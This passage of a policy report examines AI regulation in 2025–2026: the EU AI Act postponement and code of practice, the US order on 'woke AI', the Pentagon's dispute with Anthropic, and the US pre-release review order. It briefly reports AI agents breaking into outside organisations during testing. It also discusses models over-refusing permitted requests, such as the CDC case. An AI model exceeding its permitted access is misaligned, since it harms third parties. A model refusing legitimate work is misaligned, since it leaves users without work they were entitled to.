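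In a BBC interview on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). As of early December 2026, there was no frontier AI bill, and British testing remained voluntary.

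Reynolds described an extreme form of delay cost, in which British users wait indefinitely for a model that others already have. Opponents of SB 1047 made a similar prediction about California, but American developers can leave Britain out more easily because it is a smaller market. The dispute over access supports both sides of the debate over mandatory testing. If the law had required AISI to test every model before its British release, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to choose in September between defying the White House and withholding their models from British customers. Without such a law, AISI could not insist on access, and the models went on sale anyway.

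A narrower law might avoid some of this. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes a short bill on frontier safety that leaves thresholds and test methods to technical authorities, who could change them as models improve. The bill would not make AISI a regulator, so that developers continue to trust it with their models. Companies may share less with a tester that can punish them, and AISI's best results have depended on access to unfiltered models that few laws would require developers to provide.

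## The EU postpones parts of the AI Act, 2025 to 2026

While British ministers put off their first law on frontier AI, the EU postponed parts of a law it had already passed. In July 2026 it delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months, nine days before the first of them were due to apply. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

### The Draghi report

The case for delay grew out of a wider worry about Europe's economy. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had asked Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, to report on the EU's competitiveness. In *The future of European competitiveness*, Draghi (2024) counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He criticised the AI Act's extra duties for models above a computing threshold, which some leading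 models already exceeded. ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, quoted him as warning, "We are killing our companies". He also argued in the report that only large companies, often from outside the EU, could afford to comply with so many rules.

Draghi supported this argument with counts of laws and regulators rather than an estimate of the AI Act's cost. His report offers better evidence for other explanations of Europe's weakness in AI. American start-ups attracted 61% of global AI start-up funding, European ones attracted 6%, and American developers had built about 70% of foundational models since 2017. The AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, so it can explain little of that gap, although the prospect of it may have deterred some investors. *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called regulation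 only one possible cause of Europe's problems and probably not the most important.

The figure that Draghi's supporters quote most often is about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, rather than the AI Act. In a September 2025 speech, Draghi (2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*) said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20% compared with American ones. Bruegel replied that the GDPR raises this cost deliberately, because it limits companies to the personal data they need.

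Industry was still relying on old estimates of that cost. DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025) took its annual figure from the 2021 study for the Commission, which had started from a hypothetical system costing €170,000.

### The campaign for a pause

The US government added to the pressure. Vice President JD Vance attacked the EU's "excessive" regulation in February 2025, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). In April, the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose its draft code of practice for general-purpose models.

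In June, Poland proposed that the EU "stop the clock" on the Act. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, supported the proposal and said the Act's demands were already penalising developers and small businesses. The only rules then in force banned a few practices and required companies to make sure their staff understood AI.

On 3 July, 46 executives signed a letter asking for a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models, due a month later, and for high-risk systems, due in August 2026. They included the heads of Airbus, Mistral, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. They called the rules "unclear, overlapping", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, and argued that the rules threatened Europe's AI developers and other industries' ability to use AI. The signatories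 appear to have offered no estimate of compliance costs or lost sales.

The Commission's position changed several times. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reported that in June the Commission was open to a pause if the tools companies needed for compliance were late. In July it declined to offer a general grace period. In September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules. A Commission official said this was "not on the table", according to Slaughter and May's *Can Brussels change one year after Draghi*, but the Commission proposed a pause two months later.

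### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have begun once technical standards or similar guidance were ready, and no later than a final deadline. Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates. Their talks failed in April 2026, but they reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

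The table compares the dates, using the Commission's proposal and the account of the final law in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

| Duty | Original date | Proposed in November 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, such as software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | When standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | When standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
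| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | No change | No change |

The relief will last much longer than 16 months for some products. A stand-alone system that goes on sale before 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk duties only if the developer substantially modifies it after that date. A company that launches recruitment software in mid-2027 could therefore keep selling the same version for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

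The Omnibus also reduced the number of systems and companies subject to the AI Act's full duties. An AI feature in a product no longer counts as a safety component if it only improves convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger people. Legislators moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime. The Commission has to write equivalent duties into machinery law, and these should apply by August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets now also qualify for the simpler documents and lower maximum fines that were previously reserved for small and medium-sized firms.

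A company that builds a product on its own general-purpose model now answers only to the AI Office, instead of to regulators in up to 27 countries. This change will probably save large developers money without weakening any duty.

The ban on sexual images works in the opposite direction, because it is effectively a rule on what a model must refuse. It covers image generators that were not designed to make such images if users can predictably produce them and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. Complying will probably make generators refuse some requests for harmless pictures. The Commission's savings estimate does not account for these refusals, because the ban was not in its proposal.

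### How the Commission estimated the savings

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated, in a five-part calculation, that the proposed changes to the AI Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year. The Commission's better-known figure of up to €5 billion by 2029 covers its whole package on AI, data and cybersecurity, according to its *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025).

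| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| No compulsory training of staff in AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Later start for high-risk duties | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Central supervision by the AI Office | 62 fewer officials × 2,000 hours × €30 | €3.7 million |
| Lighter documents for medium-sized companies | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
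| No registration of exempted systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €0.15 million |

The largest item, the training duty, has little to do with the safety of AI systems. Legislators added it while negotiating the Act, so the 2021 estimate did not cover it. The €1,000 average is an assumption. In a survey of companies that had promised to apply parts of the Act early, 36% of those who answered put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year and 17% at €10,000 to €50,000. The staff chose a much lower figure because large companies were overrepresented and many companies would train their employees anyway. Eunews (2025) attributed savings of €225 million to simpler requirements for smaller firms, but almost all of that sum comes from dropping the training duty.

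For the delay, the European Commission started from its own 2021 estimate that the high-risk duties would cost up to €500 million a year, plus €100 million for checking compliance. It then used the survey to work out how much more companies would pay if they had to comply without standards. A fifth of respondents expected their costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% expected a rise of 50 to 80%, and 26.67% a rise of 20 to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The average of 34% can be reproduced as

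0.2 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 + 0.4 × 0 ≈ 34.

This treats the companies that gave no figure as if they expected no increase. Without them, the average would be about 57%, and the saving would be €113 million to €340 million. But the survey had only 44 respondents, and the percentages for this question are consistent with either 15 or 30 answers. The estimate depends on the predictions of no more than 18 companies, multiplied by a total from 2021 that nobody had checked against experience. The European Commission acknowledged that there were "no reliable calculations" of compliance costs, because most of the Act did not yet apply.

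The total includes nothing for lost capability or late products. The staff warned that a shortage of approved examiners could delay sales but, like the 2021 study, gave no figure for the delay.

### Missing standards and lost innovation

The official reason for the delay was that the standards were not ready. In May 2023 the Commission had asked the European standards bodies to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law, and in some cases it can assess its own product instead of paying an outside examiner. The standards bodies missed their deadline of 31 August 2025. Many governments were late too, and by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be the point of contact for enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

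This is a good argument for some delay, even if the duties are worth their cost. Without standards, a company might pay for tests in 2026 and then have to repeat them in a different form a year later. Companies also complained most about uncertainty. In the Commission's survey, 75% of respondents mentioned ambiguous requirements or a lack of guidance, and 52.5% mentioned late standards.

Supporters of the innovation argument said that the duties would keep useful products off the European market even with every standard in place. Their argument helps explain the lighter treatment of medium-sized companies and machinery, but they produced very little evidence for it. Draghi himself wanted the high-risk rules paused "until we better understand the drawbacks", and in the same speech he said that the Act's first rules had taken effect without major complications.

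The executives had asked for a pause in both the high-risk duties and the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission postponed the high-risk duties, for which it had no standards. It had published a code of practice for general-purpose models, and it kept to its timetable for them. This suggests that the Commission's decision depended more on whether standards and guidance were ready than on concerns about innovation.

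Consumer and rights groups opposed any delay. On 9 July 2025, 52 organisations and experts, including the European consumer organisation BEUC, wrote to the Commission to oppose reopening the Act, according to EDRi's *Open letter* (2025). They feared that a postponement would begin a wider retreat from protections that had taken years to negotiate. The EU's data protection authorities also warned that later dates could affect fundamental rights. Some groups told the Commission that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

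The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticised the Commission for counting the savings from its changes but not the drawbacks. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 might have to pay again to adapt to the new rules. Ending the registration of exempted systems would save each company only €100, but would make it harder for regulators to see who was claiming an exemption. The Commission had not done a full impact assessment, which would have had to consider such effects. These criticisms of the method are sound, but they do not show that the delay did more harm than good, since nobody seems to have estimated how many people the high-risk rules would have protected in the extra 16 months.

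### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The code of practice had also been late. The AI Office was supposed to publish it in early May 2025, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but released it on 10 July, a week after the executives' letter. Independent experts wrote it over several drafts, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in another way that they meet the Act's binding duties.

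Two of the code's chapters, on documentation and copyright, apply to general-purpose models of every kind. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a developer has to:

- assess whether it could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, escape human control or manipulate people on a large scale;
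- look for other serious risks, including to fundamental rights;
- test the model, normally with the help of independent evaluators;
- decide, by criteria it has set in advance, whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The developer reports all this to the AI Office by the time of release, or up to 15 working days later in some cases, and does not have to wait for a reply. The code therefore adds compliance costs and testing time, but it does not create a queue like the one for China's filing system. A developer that finds an unacceptable risk has to fix or withhold the model, which could make the model less capable or lose the developer months of sales.

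Earlier drafts of the code required every developer of such a model to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, made this optional despite protests from rights groups, and the final list of compulsory risks contains only the four above. The final code also lets developers skip outside evaluation if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

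Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, as did Mistral, whose chief executive had asked for a two-year pause weeks earlier. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the rules on copyright.

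These reasons suggest that safety testing was not the main obstacle. The large American developers already tested their models under their own policies, so the safety chapter added less to their costs than its length implies. The copyright chapter affects what they can train on, so it could also make their models less capable.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The invented company in the first section takes in $1.2 billion a year, so 3% would be $36 million, well above the $20 million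 that a 30-day delay costs it when customers are patient. Ignoring the rules to launch earlier is therefore much riskier in the EU than in California.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. If the Commission began to evaluate models routinely before release, a unit that small could become a bottleneck.

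So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 developers received them. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and training data.

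The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during the summer in which their agents broke into outside organisations. It had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in from a company blog post. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the agents were being tested, and the Act exempts much of the testing done before a product goes on sale.

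On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December 2026, the Commission appeared not to have done any of this or fined any developer under these powers. The burden on developers up to that point was the staff time spent answering questions.

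### Late launches in Europe

Companies do sometimes release AI products later in the EU than elsewhere. The table lists some well-documented cases.

| Product | First launch elsewhere | EU launch | Delay | Law or reason involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Almost 4 months | Privacy law; the Irish regulator wanted more information |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Privacy law; a dispute over training on users' posts |
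| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Not licensed to EU developers at launch | Withheld | "Unpredictable" regulation, mainly privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition law |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Almost 3 months | No specific law named |
| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Competition law |

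Privacy law or competition law was the stated cause in five of the six cases. The competition law is the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open some features to rivals. Apple said this could force it to weaken its users' security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, thought Apple's decision showed how AI could protect the company's market position.

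The AI Act could not have directly delayed most of these products, because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Companies may still have delayed releases in anticipation of those duties, or because they wanted legal advice on several new laws at once. Sora was also unavailable at first in the United Kingdom, where the AI Act does not apply, so the Act cannot be the whole explanation.

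A company's stated reason for a delay is weak evidence of the actual cause. Apple and Meta were in disputes with European regulators when they delayed these products, and they gained bargaining power by telling customers that the law was responsible. A late launch can also have commercial causes, such as translation, a shortage of computing power or a decision to serve the largest market first. But this list also misses products that companies quietly decided never to offer in Europe.

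The delays matter to European users even if the AI Act did not cause them. If Europe supplied a fifth of the invented company's revenue, a five-month delay there would cost it about $20 million when customers are patient, the same as a 30-day delay worldwide. Postponing the high-risk duties would not have brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones sooner, because Apple's objection was to the Digital Markets Act.

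## The US government objects to limits built into models, 2025 to 2026

The complaints about lost capability described so far came mostly from companies that had to follow government rules. From July 2025 the US government complained too, as a customer. It argued that limits and political choices developers had added to their models made the models less useful to federal agencies, and it used its purchasing power to get those limits and choices removed.

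### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order covers only language models that federal agencies buy. Under its two principles, a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and its developer should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

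Trump presented the problem as a loss of accuracy. One example in the order was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. Another was a model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other groups, a form of over-refusal. The order gave no figures for how often this happened or how much it had harmed any agency.

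Agencies have applied the order mainly through paperwork. In December 2025 the White House budget office told them to update their purchasing rules by March 2026 and to obtain basic documents from suppliers, including a description of the model and its acceptable-use policy. Agencies must also give users a way to report biased answers. Unlike China's standard, which sets pass marks for what a model must refuse and must answer, the American order includes no such test, so most of its direct burden is compliance cost. Suppliers still risk having to pay for removing their models if an agency ends a contract over a violation.

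In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a stricter contract clause. It would let agencies use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose and bar the system from refusing work on the basis of the supplier's own policies. By then the Pentagon had made the same demand of Anthropic.

### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military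 users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn, during talks about a new Pentagon platform, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In the same memorandum, he told the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning", combining the complaint about woke AI with the one about military limits.

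Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

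Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer soon ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close".

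### Contract terms and trained refusals

A developer can limit a model's use through a contract, filters or training. Both disputed limits were contract terms. According to the District Court, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, has a monitor that records risk scores, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The company also can't read the Pentagon's prompts or change a model after deployment. The contract alone would not have stopped Claude Gov from helping an officer with a prohibited use.

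These terms therefore did not reduce the model's abilities, though the Pentagon lost permission to use some of them. Under the formula given earlier, the model's safety tax would be zero.

A model trained to refuse some requests may decline them even when the contract allows them. The government's main example of refusals came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's needs. Nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC was dissatisfied with the result.

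The parties can remove a contract term by signing a new contract, but a trained refusal remains until the developer supplies a different model. Government lawyers did not keep the two kinds of limit separate in court. They said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect its moral views, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Anthropic could not have removed that fear by accepting "all lawful uses".

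### The argument about who decides

Elected officials and the laws Congress passes already limit what the American military may do. A supplier that adds its own prohibitions can block a legal operation, and voters can't remove the supplier's executives. In April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, stated the government's position that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported.

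Michael gave the most concrete example of the difficulty. He declared that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception for a prohibited use. An officer who has minutes to respond to an attack may not have time to wait for the company's answer.

The government also worried about reliability. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, in Defense News, 2026) quotes an appeals court's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Testing before deployment reduces this risk but can't eliminate it. If a model wrongly refuses one request in a thousand, a test of 300 similar requests has about a 74% chance of finding no refusals. The concern is reasonable for any model with trained refusals, including those of Anthropic's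 competitors, but it doesn't justify objecting to a contract term.

Anthropic did not claim a right to run military operations. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could be grave. Anthropic has good evidence about Claude's reliability because it trained the model and studied how it fails. But the Pentagon also tests each model before using it, and a limit based on reliability should end when the models become reliable enough.

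The argument about surveillance would apply even if the models worked perfectly. Amodei told officials that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law was not written with this in mind. An agency might lawfully hold millions of records, more than its staff could ever read, and a model could read them all and assemble a profile of each person. Anthropic's critics can reply that Congress, not a company, should close such gaps. That objection is fair in principle, but it leaves the public without the protection until Congress acts.

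The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions reduced its capabilities little or not at all at the time. The Pentagon was defending its authority to change its mind later without a supplier's consent.

### Evidence that the limits impeded operations

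The public record contains no case in which Anthropic's limits stopped or delayed a military operation. Both restrictions had applied throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude. Anthropic said that, apart from the contract negotiations, it had received only positive feedback from its government customers, and the government did not dispute this.

Michael came closest to giving an example when he declared that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. He identified no attempt to stop that use, and before the designation Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

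Michael's original memo had raised the more serious risk that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic replied that a deployed model is fixed and that the company cannot access it. The government offered no contrary evidence and dropped the claim. It argued instead that a later version might contain hidden changes. The District Court noted that the Pentagon controls when it installs a new version, and that its audit of existing Anthropic technology had reported no malicious changes.

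The lack of past interference doesn't prove that there will be none in the future, particularly with systems that nobody fully understands. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models. The government believed Anthropic was different because of a loss of trust.

### The cost of replacing Claude

No agency, including the Pentagon, appears to have published an estimate of the cost of replacing Claude. The six-month phase-out suggests that the cost was not trivial, since officials kept using a supplier they had just called a security risk. Some civilian agencies moved much faster. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the first week, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons paused work it was funding that used Claude.

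Contractors also faced costs. Their trade associations told the court that companies had ended contracts, frozen partnerships and begun to re-engineer products for the government. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, so replacement was possible in at least some cases, though how well the substitutes performed is unknown.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity would have made these costs far higher, but the government later conceded that no law authorised it. According to a law firm's summary, Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under one of the two designations, they could also use it as a general tool to write software for the Pentagon's national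 security systems.

The government's interest in Anthropic's next model is better evidence of the capability it could lose by excluding the company. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. News reports that month indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it, and White House officials discussed further collaboration with Amodei. A government that excludes one of the few leading developers may therefore give up more capability than it would by accepting two restrictions on uses it says it doesn't plan.

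Anthropic told the court that the full measures would cost it an estimated 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. These figures come from a company seeking an injunction, and the court's early order prevented much of the loss. But the dispute shows how expensive a limit can become when only one developer keeps it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that agreement were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo.

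### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The courts reached opposite conclusions about nearly the same conduct.

| | Defence procurement law (Section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March 2026: blocked the designation | 8 April 2026: refused to block it |
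| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |

The District Court held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. It also found that the designation did not fit Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system or secretly add unwanted functions. Anthropic, by contrast, had stated its terms openly. Lin also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

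The appeals court gave much more weight to the government's judgment. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April the court contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology during a war. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes its conclusion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering the continued use of Claude a national security risk. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

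The statutes may explain part of the difference, because the 2018 law defines the risk as coming from "any person", not only an adversary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson nevertheless dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

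On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

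As of early December 2026, the designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but civilian agencies may use it. Anthropic has kept both restrictions, and the Pentagon still wants its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use.

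## The US order on pre-release review, May and June 2026

In early April 2026, about a month after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company announced Mythos, a model that pushed the Trump administration towards reviewing AI models before release. Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. The company withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to a small group of technology firms and banks, under the name Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading bankers, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

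Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AISI. The White House had meanwhile blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, which Kahn called an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. The government had thus begun to control releases informally before anyone signed an order, and any fair estimate of the capability lost to the order has to use that control as its baseline.

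### The testing agreements of 5 May

On 5 May the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, as they do for AISI. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities.

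CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and a spokesperson said the parties had updated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Five leading American developers had therefore agreed to federal testing before the White House finished drafting its order. None of the agreements appears to have set a public minimum or maximum test length.

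The centre was nevertheless politically weak. In April the White House had removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that later in May the Commerce Department took details of the new agreements off its website without explanation. Intelligence officials wanted a larger role in testing, and the Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead role.

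### From 90 days to 30

Officials spent several weeks negotiating an executive order. Some wanted the government to see new models first, without the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further and suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, sharply criticized the idea in public.

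The draft order was voluntary. Its full text, printed in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, let developers give the government access to their most capable models for "up to 90 days". Gold's *Trump could sign AI executive order as soon as Thursday* reported that some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. The day before the planned signing, one person briefed on the talks expected companies to commit to about two weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump delays executive order on AI oversight hours before planned signing* (2026).

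The scheme was voluntary and 90 days was the maximum, so a company could have offered 14 days and still taken part. Objecting to the maximum made sense only if companies expected officials to press them for the full 90 days.

The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on Thursday 21 May. Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, President Trump spoke with David Sacks, his former AI adviser, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way. Musk later denied killing the order, according to the headline of The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*.

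Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. There were also other explanations. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", and Politico reported that several chief executives had been unable to attend and would have sent subordinates. The public record does not establish that the president's stated concern about delay was the deciding factor.

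Trump also faced pressure to support testing. That week Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president had signed a letter asking for it to be compulsory. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 79% favoured government tests before release.

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration it could not put off a framework forever. After a meeting on 1 June, which Sacks joined by phone, Trump concluded that enough of the industry would accept 30 days. He signed Executive Order 14409 the next day without a ceremony.

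The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order: the window had shrunk from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary had been added to the list of officials to be consulted. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks and a White House colleague with pushing for a clause against compulsory licensing, but the draft that Trump rejected already contained the same clause, word for word, so any success they had on that point came before 21 May. The last-minute objections about delay shortened the window but did not change the rest of the review process.

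### What Section 3 provides

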